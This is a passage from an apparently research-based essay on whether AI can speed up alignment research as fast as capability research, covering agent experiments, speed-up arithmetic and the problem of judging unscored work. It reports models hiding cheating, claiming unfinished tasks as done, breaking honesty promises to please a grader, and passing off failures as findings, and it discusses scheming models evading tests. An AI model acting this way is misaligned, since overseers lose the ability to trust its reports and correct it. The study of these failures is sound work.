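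The comparison with the released model also favours Sonnet 5, because it was directly optimizing the audit score. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks, which a production model would normally receive. The result is still the closest so far to one round of the procedure that Bowkis and colleagues describe, and the weaker model made real progress on aligning the stronger one. But the gap in capability was small and the early version already had some alignment training, so the result is weak evidence about a successor far more capable than the model aligning it.

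### A score fixed in advance

Agents have had similar success in work not specific to alignment. *Athanor* (2026) describes a team of four agents that trained Qwen3-4B-Base on six tasks for 104 hours, at a cost of about $12,000. The model's score rose from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 scored by the developer's released version. On a matching set of held-out tests, it rose from 9.2 to 48.2, against 47.9 for the developer's version. The agents mostly combined known methods and fixed problems they found through their own measurements. As in Anthropic's studies, they were short of varied ideas, and the work required an automatic way to score the desired behaviour.

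Both Anthropic studies depended on such a score, which people had fixed before the agents started. For the April study, the researchers chose the models and data, defined success as PGR, and kept the correct labels on a separate server. For the August study, they read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for every benchmark they considered, to check that it measured the right behaviour. They also had to anticipate how a model might improve its score in the wrong way, such as by refusing more requests. The agents could then test hundreds of ideas without a person judging each one.

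People may be hardest to replace in designing the score. *Aligning Autoresearch* studied agents creating benchmarks and found that people still played a pivotal part, especially in coming up with ideas. In the August study, human ideas made no difference once the benchmarks existed.

A fixed score also limits agents to failures that someone has already built a test for. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. Each test for these would be slow, and the August researchers worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability. Many alignment questions have no agreed score, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that human reviewers are likely to miss the mistakes agents make on these. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents without a fixed target did all the engineering, from literature reviews to finished papers. Expert reviewers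 objected to choices that no score had checked, such as hand-picked test cases and a measure that might be circular.

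## Whether alignment research speeds up as much as capability research

The models that found alignment methods in Anthropic's experiments can also help build more capable models. Alignment research could therefore become several times faster and still fall further behind capability research. The outcome depends on which of Carlsmith's two feedback loops is stronger, the one that drives capability or the one that drives safety.

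### Two loops that run on the same models

Each new model can strengthen the feedback loops in both alignment and capability research. Which one gets ahead depends on how much AI speeds up each kind of work, when each loop starts, and how much computing power and staff each gets.

The capability loop can probably start earlier than the safety loop. A capability team can use a model's ideas as soon as they work, because a better training method improves results even if the model that proposed it is untrustworthy. The safety loop requires *safe* access to the model, so people first have to establish that they can rely on its help. Carlsmith adds that a scheming model might deliberately do worse in some fields than in others, and alignment would be an obvious choice. If capability research ran at ten times its old pace, it would make five years of ordinary progress during a six-month delay in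 starting the safety loop.

On the other hand, Carlsmith expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do alignment research as well as top experts. If so, somebody will probably have such a model for at least some time before humans lose control, but that time is only useful if the developer spends it on alignment.

Leike argues that alignment gains more from automation because fewer people work on it. This requires the developer to give alignment a much larger share of the automated researchers than its share of existing staff. Suppose a developer has 50 alignment researchers and 950 capability researchers, and adds 2,000 automated researchers, each as productive as a person. If it gives each group 1,000 of them, the alignment workforce grows 21-fold and the capability workforce only about twofold. If it divides them in proportion to existing staff, both workforces triple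 and alignment's share stays the same. Carlsmith lists too little computing power, staff, money and attention from leaders among the ways a developer could fail even with an alignment MVP.

Equal speed-ups would also leave the relative pace of the two kinds of research unchanged. If alignment research is already too slow, making both ten times faster would only mean that a dangerous model arrives sooner, still before the alignment problem is solved.

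### An example with Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the total speed-up of a job when only part of it gets faster. If AI does a share *a* of the work *k* times faster, then

total speed-up = 1 / [(1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*]

Leike's calculation about automating 99% of tasks is the special case in which AI does its share in almost no time.

In this invented example, AI can do 80% of alignment work and 95% of capability work, in both cases 20 times faster. Alignment research speeds up by 1/(0.20 + 0.04), or about 4.2 times, and capability research by 1/(0.05 + 0.0475), or about 10.3 times. Alignment researchers would see their field speed up, but they would make only about 40% as much progress as before for each step forward in capability.

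The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Alignment speed-up | Capability speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4.2 | 10.3 |
| AI does its share of alignment work instantly | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| AI can do 97% of alignment work | 12.7 | 10.3 |
| Four times as many people do the rest of the alignment work | 11.1 | 10.3 |
| AI can speed up only 75% of capability work | 4.2 | 3.5 |

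Faster AI barely speeds up alignment research in this case, because people still have to do a fifth of the work at the old pace. Alignment research would speed up more than capability research if more of the alignment work were automated, if more people did the rest, or if capability research met a new obstacle, such as long waits for training runs to finish.

Adding people may be feasible. Arb Research put safety teams at under 5% of staff at the large developers, so a developer could quadruple its team and still have over 80% of its staff on other work. But the newcomers would have to be about as good as the existing researchers, and the work would have to be easy to divide among them.

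### Reasons to expect a lag

Capability research has clearer measures of success than alignment research. Carlsmith describes much of it as "number-go-up" work, judged mainly by whether a precise score has improved. Some alignment research has such scores, but a good deal of it doesn't, so AI can probably take over a larger share of capability research at first. Alignment is also a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train a model on and few experts who can grade a model's attempts.

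Slow tests are a second problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* warns that they may cause alignment to improve more slowly than capability. If each test took three days instead of half an hour, the study's agents would not have finished one within their 48-hour limit. More computing power would let them run more tests at once, but would not shorten each test.

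Rare failures make this worse. If a model does something dangerous in one long run out of 100, a researcher needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Researchers then have to repeat the runs to test whether a new method helped. The study suggests training a model to forecast which methods will work, so that researchers run only the most promising long experiments. It also suggests looking for short tests that predict the results of long ones.

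This disadvantage is probably smaller than it first appears, because capability researchers face slow tests too. A developer that wants a model to complete week-long projects has to let it attempt some. But capability researchers are usually testing whether a model succeeds often, which takes far fewer runs than measuring a rare failure.

In 2022, Leike conceded that a system very similar to an alignment MVP might speed up capability research even more. Whether it would depends on how many tasks the two kinds of research share. He reasoned that by the time a system could contribute much to alignment, it might already be automating machine-learning research in general. He replied that this would probably happen anyway. That is a reasonable defence against the charge that building an alignment MVP would itself speed up AI, but it gives no reason to think that alignment would keep pace.

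### Reasons to expect alignment to keep up

Alignment research also benefits from its similarity to capability research. Any tool that writes training code, finds bugs or runs standard evaluations is useful for both, and AI companies will build such tools for commercial reasons. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike says decisions requiring research taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's time. If AI can do everything else, it might automate about as large a share of alignment work as of capability work.

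Judgement can become the main obstacle even if it takes only 5% of the time today. If AI does the other 95% of the work 20 times faster, judgement will take about half of the remaining time. Leike would make up for weak judgement by running many cheap experiments, as in the April study, and having models replicate the most interesting findings many times. This would not be possible if the tests were slow.

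Carlsmith is also somewhat reassured that research in other fields is hard to judge. If AI companies struggle to check automated work in capability research or biology, this will slow their own progress, and they will spend heavily on a solution that alignment researchers can use too. But he thinks mistakes in other fields may matter less, so a solution that is good enough for them might not be good enough for alignment. Automation of science in general may also come too late, when AI-driven capability research is already moving very fast.

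Developers can also choose what to automate first. Carlsmith would start with alignment research that experiments can check, do an enormous amount of it, and use the results to make the rest easier to automate. This could raise the automated share of the research over time, whereas the Amdahl's law example keeps that share fixed.

### What is known about alignment work

By the end of 2025, Claude had taken over most of the coding and transcript reading on Anthropic's alignment team. As a rough measure of how much this helped, Leike cites an informal poll from around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 that November. Alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep access to language models and coding tools. A manager who would give up 10% must believe that the tools make the remaining people at least 1/0.9, or about 1.1, times as productive. For 25%, the figure is about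 1.3. These are minimum values because the managers might have given up even more staff to keep the tools. The poll is a year old, and Anthropic has since released much stronger models.

A speed-up of 1.1 to 1.3 is far below the 4.2 in the invented example, even though Claude was already writing nearly all the code. This may be because writing code was only part of the job, or because managers were thinking about headcount rather than research progress. Anthropic's 2026 experiments suggest much larger gains on problems with a fixed score, but they don't show how much of alignment research consists of such problems.

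### What is known about AI development in general

The better-known figures for 2026 cover either AI research and development at Anthropic as a whole or the capability of its models. None measures alignment research separately.

Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent in February 2025. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that by September the company described Claude as leading about a quarter of its research and development.

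Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published a formula in July for converting one into the other:

*U* = [*βg*^(*σ*−1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ*−1))

Here *U* is how much more productive the researcher becomes, *β* is the weight of coding in the job, *g* is how much faster AI makes an hour of coding, and *σ* is how easily extra code can substitute for other work. Nobody observes *g* directly, and researchers shift their time towards coding when AI makes it faster, which also affects how much code they produce. METR found that for an eightfold rise in code, *U* hardly depends on *σ*, so the simplest version of the formula, *U* = 8^*β*, is close enough. If coding was half the job, for example, the researcher is about 2.8 times as productive. The same calculation would apply to an alignment researcher whose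 code output had risen eightfold.

The best evidence on the overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

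The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the data include models from other companies. Including unreleased models also makes a large difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could argue for a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case. However, according to Mowshowitz, METR's researchers had not expected much acceleration, so their expectations are less likely to have biased the result.

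The doubling applies only to well-defined tasks, where a model's answer is clearly right or wrong, and these are the easiest tasks to improve models on. This is the most important limit on using the finding to support the premise that alignment will keep pace. The finding shows that the capability loop has started, but it doesn't show how fast the safety loop is running.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

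Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the training methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so research progress rises with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to work roughly four to nine times as fast (2² to 3²). Working faster also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises her very uncertain estimate to about ten times.

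Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's estimate. Such reports deserve caution. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey about model use provided little evidence, partly because such questions are hard to answer accurately.

Others disagree about how labour translates into progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written about an earlier Anthropic model, quotes the company's estimate that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. The piece takes the view that making researchers 40 times faster would do much more than double progress. The speed-up needed to double progress could be about 10 times or about 40 times, depending on whose model is right.

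Alignment research has the same problem. If labour and experiments matter equally there too, making alignment researchers ten times faster without giving them more computing power speeds up their progress only about 3.2 times. Work that needs fewer or smaller experiments would speed up more, by about 5 times if computing power had a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5. A developer that gives its alignment team plenty of AI labour but little computing power for experiments could easily overestimate how much it is helping.

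### Forecasts for 2027

METR's estimate has already changed some forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a report by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. All the forecasters involved now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

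Even in their most aggressive forecast three months earlier, a speed-up this large had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. The group isn't sure what its model got wrong. Its new forecasts rely more on METR's report than on any other evidence, so they do not independently confirm that report. If the forecasts are right, alignment researchers may have about a year before AI can fully replace human researchers. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align such a system.

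### Slowing capability to gain time

Slowing capability research would give alignment research more time, and automating alignment research would shorten the necessary delay. Suppose that, in the original example with Amdahl's law, the alignment work and the capability work for a superintelligence would each take ten years without AI. With AI's help, the alignment work would take 2.4 years and the capability work just under one, so developers would have to delay the superintelligence by about 1.4 years. If AI helped only with capability work, they would have to delay it by about nine years.

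This is close to Carlsmith's position. He thinks restraint is extremely important, but he worries that a long global pause would be very hard to achieve. He argues that if developers can manage only a short pause, their prospects depend heavily on whether they can safely automate alignment research. A pause would probably help most once models are good at this research, because a developer could keep running many copies of them while it held back the next model. An earlier pause would mainly give human researchers more time.

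Support for slowing down now comes from inside the industry. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world should have a way to pause AI development, and to verify the pause, before AI can build its own successors. Fortune (2026) described this as urging an industry-wide pause, which goes further than asking for a way to pause. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They also think China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher trained in the near future, so a leading company could not count on its lead to give it time for unhurried safety work.

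Assuming that any of this will happen would be risky. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI progress from accelerating further over the next year, so a slowdown would probably have to be deliberate. Developers also need to know when to begin one. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. At the current pace, a dispute that takes four months to become public could use up much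 of the time a slowdown was meant to provide.

Carlsmith also worries that the promise of automated safety research could distract from restraint or make people complacent. A company might decide not to slow down because it expects its models to solve alignment later.

A developer that can't get its rivals to slow down can still move resources from capability research to alignment research. Suppose it raises alignment's share of its research computing power from 5% to 20%, which cuts capability's share from 95% to 80%. With labour unchanged, Cotra's square-root rule implies that alignment research would go twice as fast, while capability research would slow by only about 8%. The rule is crude and may not hold for alignment, but it suggests that the smaller field can gain a lot without slowing the larger one much.

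## Judging research that has no clear score

In Anthropic's 2026 experiments, a program scored the methods the agents tried. Much alignment research has no such program, so someone has to read the work and decide whether it is right. Leike told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that he expected judging the work to be easier than doing it.

Work in other fields is often easier to check than to produce. For example, a mathematician may need years to find a proof that a colleague can check in a week. In alignment, Leike also counts on AI assistance and on the reviewers' knowledge of their own field.

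But even if a research proposal is much easier to judge than to write, reviewers could still often misjudge it. The plan's success depends on how often they are wrong and how many bad proposals they have to sort through.

### How accurate reviewers need to be

Suppose automated researchers produce 1,000 ideas, and 10 of them are good. Reviewers pass 90% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. They pass 9 good ideas and about 50 bad ones, so only about 15% of the ideas that pass are good, even though the reviewers judged 95% of all the ideas correctly. The share is this low because bad ideas far outnumber good ones.

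If an experiment can test each idea that passes review, the reviewers' mistakes only waste time. At one test a week, the team would find a good idea about every six and a half weeks. If no experiment can tell good ideas from bad ones, the developer has to rely on the ideas that passed, most of which are bad.

Leike hoped to pick the best of 1,000,000 ideas, but producing more ideas doesn't change the proportion of good ones among those that pass review. Reviewers would pass 9,000 good ideas and nearly 50,000 bad ones from a million of the same quality. Better ideas would raise the proportion. If 100 of the 1,000 were good, the same reviewers would pass 90 good ideas and 45 bad ones. Reviewers could also raise it by passing fewer bad ideas, but how well they can do that depends on the kind of research.

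### Kinds of research and how people check them

Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by the questions a reviewer has to ask.

| Kind of research | What the reviewer asks | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | Did a precise score improve? | Raising the PGR of a training method |
| Normal science | Does the hypothesis fit the data, and does it predict anything new? | Finding out whether a model behaves better when it suspects a test |
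| Conceptual research | Is the argument right? | Deciding what an honesty test on today's models implies about a superintelligence |

Carlsmith counts physics and biology as normal science. He includes mathematics because mathematicians have strong, well-established ways to check a proof. His main examples of conceptual research are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. In these fields, reviewers mostly have to rely on thinking through the argument, and people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

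He thinks much alignment research is normal science, so he is fairly optimistic about judging it, although he expects that to be harder than reading off a score. He is less optimistic about judging the conceptual part.

Cotton-Barratt divides alignment work into experimental, conceptual and direct work. Designing measures could fall under either of the first two. The people who run alignment experiments currently tend to design the measures too, and this is often the hardest part. But Cotton-Barratt counts it as conceptual research, because he can easily imagine AI taking over the rest of the experimental work without taking over the design of measures.

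People disagree about how much of the field has a trustworthy score. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike writes that researchers have made progress measurable in many areas. Performance gap recovered (PGR) covers weak-to-strong supervision and scalable oversight, and behavioural audits cover the models that companies release. One reader replied that PGR can be computed but does not reflect the hard problem researchers want to study. A reviewer can confirm in minutes that PGR went up, but whether it is the right measure is a conceptual question.

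Cotton-Barratt sees little reason to speed up the automation of experiments, which he expects to happen anyway. He thinks it would be more useful to give the agents better metrics to optimize, which for now requires more conceptual work by people.

### The client who cannot judge the expert

The alignment researcher John Wentworth doubts that people can hand over work they don't understand. His *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can draw these, but the client concludes that the task is possible in principle.

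Wentworth expects people who ask an AI to solve alignment to be in the client's position. In his example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. Researchers look inside the model and find no attempt at deception, because it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss concludes that the answer is trustworthy. But the model produced its answer without evaluating whether the plan would work, so the answer is worthless even though it isn't a lie. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler.

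The same ignorance makes it hard to train a better expert, because someone who can't tell expert writing from confident nonsense will reward both. Trial and error doesn't help either, because a client can't correct failures they never notice. Better software could prevent some misunderstandings, but its designer would have to know which ones to expect.

He advises people to learn more about the problem themselves, especially about aligning systems much more intelligent than humans. Even partial knowledge is useful, because a client who understands a little more will usually catch a few more mistakes.

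A reader who reviewed the essay accepts much of this but finds it uncharitable to the people it criticises, who assume that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. The reviewer argues that the world would be strange if this were mostly false, because open debate would not help people find the truth and someone who solved alignment could not convince others of it. The reviewer thinks a reckless developer would probably just follow reckless advice, but a cautious one could get some value from outsourcing if it moved one step at a time, considered each proposal at length, and had strong guardrails against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build.

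An AI could also learn to explain its answers in the way most useful to its audience, which would make the client less ignorant. But the reviewer points out that it is hard to know whether an AI that gives good explanations in training will also do so for alignment research, where its audience can't check them.

Wentworth's argument is most persuasive for conceptual questions, which may have no experts. His analogy fits experimental work less well. Anthropic's researchers could follow and check most of the methods their agents invented, although they had already used a score to pick out the ones worth reading.

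### Convincing answers that are wrong

Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment theory, worries that models become convincing faster than they become correct. Demski (2025), in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, describes asking models for new mathematical proofs. The proofs often assumed what they were supposed to prove. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while, and he took even longer to find the flaws in proofs from OpenAI's o1. He uses "slop" to mean work that looks fine at first glance but isn't.

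Proofs are no longer the best example, because models have become far better at mathematics since then and, as Demski notes, a user can ask for a proof that a computer can check. His concern still applies to arguments that no computer can check, such as the claim that a safety measure will keep working on a more capable model. In the scenario he fears, a model persuades its developer to adopt a flawed measure, the developer keeps building more capable models, and one of them turns out to be scheming.

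One commenter objected that an AI that produces slop just doesn't work very well. If its safety ideas sound good and fail, its ideas for improving AI should fail too, so it would not help anyone build something dangerous. Demski replied that developers can quickly test whether an idea improves a model in the short term and discard it if it doesn't. Long-term effects are harder to check, so bad ideas that seem to work at first would survive. This is a good answer, and it doesn't depend on alignment and capability being fundamentally different. Any research with slow feedback would have this problem, but alignment probably has more of it.

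The same commenter argued that slop isn't the central problem. In their view, if early AI systems can't align a superintelligence, it hardly matters whether they give a wrong answer or say "I don't know", because somebody will build one anyway. Demski accepted that this would be true of companies that ignored their own AI's doubts, so an honest "I don't know" helps only if the developer is willing to stop.

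Training can make the problem worse. Suppose the automated researchers in the example with 1,000 ideas learn from their reviewers' approval, and so learn to present bad ideas more persuasively. The reviewers still pass 90% of the good ideas but now pass 20% of the bad ones. The list then contains 9 good ideas and 198 bad ones, so about 4% are good. The developer might even believe that its automated researchers have improved, because the number of approved ideas has risen from about 59 to 207.

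### How honest researchers could produce a misleading safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues extend this worry to the whole procedure for aligning each new model. They conclude that the overall safety assessment could be badly wrong even if none of the agents is scheming.

The developer most wants to know whether a new model would cause a catastrophe, but cannot safely test this directly, because doing so would mean giving the model the chance to cause one. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, and someone has to judge how much it reveals about the new model.

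That judgement is a fuzzy task, meaning it has no clear criteria for success and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't define a bus exactly. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement is systematically flawed. People then tend to make the same mistakes, so asking more of them would not remove the errors. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 changed their minds.

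When agents learn from flawed judgements, their mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss, because training discourages only the errors that people notice. Even work that looks clear-cut requires judgement. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in another model, for example, has to decide which behaviour to look for, how to build the scenario, and how to interpret an ambiguous response.

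Bowkis and colleagues argue that these errors will often be harder to find than those in human research. Agents may make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to check for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model taking it. They may produce so much work that reviewers have to rush. Some arguments about superintelligence may be too difficult for people to follow. And once agents invent their own measures of success, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that relies on it.

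Most sciences recover from such mistakes because later experiments or practical failures expose them. In alignment, researchers might discover a mistake only after a misaligned model capable of irreversible harm has been released.

When a reader raised a similar objection, Leike agreed that copies of one model could share the same errors. He expects people to keep checking the important results for some time as automation grows, and thinks they can adjust the agents' instructions when they find a pattern of mistakes. He also thinks most of the small judgements in a research project don't matter much. His reply is plausible for the near future, especially as misalignment in current models is often easy to spot. But adjusting the instructions helps only with errors that people eventually notice, and Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with the errors that people don't notice.

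They don't estimate how likely this failure is. Their argument shows that ruling out scheming would not be enough to make the assessment trustworthy.

### Ten papers with one assumption in common

An assessment can also go wrong when every paper behind it is sound. It has to combine many results into one probability, and results that share an assumption can all be misleading at once. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a new model isn't scheming and all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

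An invented example shows the size of the effect. Before reading any of ten papers, a developer thinks it equally likely that a model is scheming and that it isn't. Each paper reports one test. A model that isn't scheming always passes, and a scheming model passes one time in three, so each pass is 3 to 1 evidence that the model isn't scheming. The model passes all ten tests.

If the tests are independent, the odds in favour of safety are 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. The remaining risk is about 0.002%.

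Now suppose that all ten tests work only if a certain assumption holds, for example that the model can't tell when researchers are testing it. There is a 20% chance that the assumption is false, and if it is, a scheming model passes everything. The chance that a scheming model passes all ten tests is then

0.8 × (1/3)¹⁰ + 0.2 ≈ 0.20

A model that isn't scheming passes with probability 1. Since the developer started from even odds, the risk that this model is scheming is 0.20 / (0.20 + 1), or about 17%. That is roughly 10,000 times the first estimate, although the tests and their results are the same.

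The next table shows how the risk depends on the evidence. Where there is more than one assumption, each independently has a 20% chance of being false.

| Tests passed | Risk that the model is scheming |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 1 test | 32% |
| 3 tests, all with the same assumption | 19% |
| 10 tests, all with the same assumption | 17% |
| 5 tests with one assumption and 5 with another | 4% |
| 10 tests, each with its own assumption | 0.05% |

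After the third test, more tests of the same kind are nearly worthless. Automated researchers could easily produce a thousand of them, but the risk would still be about 17%. One more test that didn't depend on the assumption, and also favoured safety by 3 to 1, would reduce the risk to about 6%.

In practice, the developer would not have the 20% figure, or even a list of the assumptions. Some links between papers are obvious, such as the use of the same interpretability tool. Others come from the agents' shared training or their reviewers' shared habits of thought. The links can also change. Ten tests might be nearly independent for one model but all fail on its successor because the new model has learned to recognise tests.

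The developer could have an agent choose a few key papers, which would be easier to combine, but would then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

### How well models judge research

Evidence from 2026 suggests that models were still much weaker at research judgement than at writing code. Much of this evidence comes from ordinary research and engineering, where people could check the work carefully enough to find the mistakes.

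In April, Ryan Greenblatt described months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. The models often skipped the harder parts of a large task and reported that they had finished. They played down problems and sometimes cheated without making this clear. In one project, Greenblatt asked a model to combine several approaches to raising a score. The model did not mention that one approach got its high score by blatant cheating, but said so immediately when he asked.

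Review by a second copy of the model helped, but the first copy's report sometimes persuaded the reviewer that a failed task had succeeded. This occasionally happened even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer exactly what sort of cheating to look for. Ratings could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that cheated got less done but looked better. Instructions and reviews he designed for particular problems fixed about 80% of one and about 50% of another.

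Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded the models for appearing to succeed on tasks that were hard to grade. He doesn't think they were deliberately sabotaging his work. He expects the problem to be worst in alignment and other fields where work is hard to check. He calls the resulting world "Slopolis", where even very capable AIs do sloppy work that looks good.

This is one researcher's experience with models that Anthropic has since replaced. He was pushing them to their limits, which probably made the problems more common. In April he gave a 70% chance that these behaviours would be much rarer within a year on tasks like his. He thought it very likely that similar ones would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and a quick human check isn't effective. The problems may therefore disappear first on tasks that are easy to check, which would make the models look more trustworthy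 than they are.

An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, gives more direct evidence that training can teach a model to please its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) wanted to distinguish a model that does what its developers want from one that does what it expects the grader to reward. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

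To separate them, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set said the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other said the reverse. They used training rather than a note in the prompt because a model might not believe the note, or might recognise it as a test. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

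The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, without any safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

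Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend on average across 14 coding tests, though its strength varied between tests. They also found that beliefs about the grader shifted the behaviour of an open OpenAI model by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points in a version that had learned to reward hack.

If automated researchers turn out this way, their honesty will depend on what they think their reviewers reward. That would be fine where reviewers can tell honest work from work that only looks honest, but on hard-to-supervise tasks they can't always tell, and the model would have a reason to write what it thinks they reward. The experiment doesn't show that released models behave like this, because released models get safety training that the tested versions lacked.

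Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. The models did better on well-defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on those that required judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

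GPT-6 Astra made one mistake much like the errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues. In a small experiment on other models, it allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Epoch's staff caught the error, but a reviewer who read only the conclusion could easily have believed the finding.

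Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though they score about the same on Epoch's index of general capability. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempts and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a problem if they are used to review research.

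Inventing a new method can be difficult even when a score is available. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", describes a test in which agents tried to match a training technique from a recent paper they had never seen. The agents' best attempt achieved 15% of the technique's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

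A single organisation ran these tests, and the last one targeted only one technique. Models are also improving quickly. In October, Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, and Epoch's staff now leave part of that work to AI. But tasks like this are easy to judge at a glance, so success on them is weak evidence that models can do conceptual research.

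### Rubrics, replication and second opinions

Leike suggests turning some fuzzy tasks into measurable ones by writing a rubric, a detailed list of what good work must contain. Researchers would have agents optimise for the rubric, see how the agents exploited it, and revise it until it was hard to exploit. Epoch's tests show that a rubric can work even for something like graphic design. But Epoch's staff do this work themselves and know what a good result looks like. Nobody has that experience with aligning a superintelligence, so a rubric for it would leave out whatever its writers failed to think of.

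He also suggests replication. It protects well against lucky results, which were a real problem in both of Anthropic's studies, but not against a flawed design. If someone reran GPT-6 Astra's experiment with the same limit on text, about the same share of runs would fail, and the false finding would look even more solid.

A second reviewer can help a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the original example of 1,000 ideas, suppose a second reviewer with the same error rates independently checks everything that passed. About 8 good ideas and 2 or 3 bad ones remain, so the share of good ideas rises from 15% to 77%. If the second reviewer makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the share stays at 15%. Two copies of one model probably fall in between. Models from different companies would share fewer mistakes, though they may have learned from much of the same text.

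Leike would also train models on examples of good research taste, which alignment researchers could provide. He doesn't think a human-level automated researcher has to go far beyond human ability, so human examples may be enough. But models trained this way would pick up the blind spots that human experts share.

### Training on easier tasks

Another approach is to train agents on tasks with known answers and hope that they also improve at related tasks whose answers aren't known. For example, researchers could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and check its predictions. The agent might then learn enough about what makes models honest to design a better test.

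Some people in the industry expect reinforcement learning on a growing range of checkable tasks to improve models' judgement in general. They can point out that models already write well, although writing has no precise score. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people are fairly good at judging writing, so models could learn to write well directly from human feedback. Models' writing ability is therefore weak evidence about how they will perform on tasks where human feedback is unreliable.

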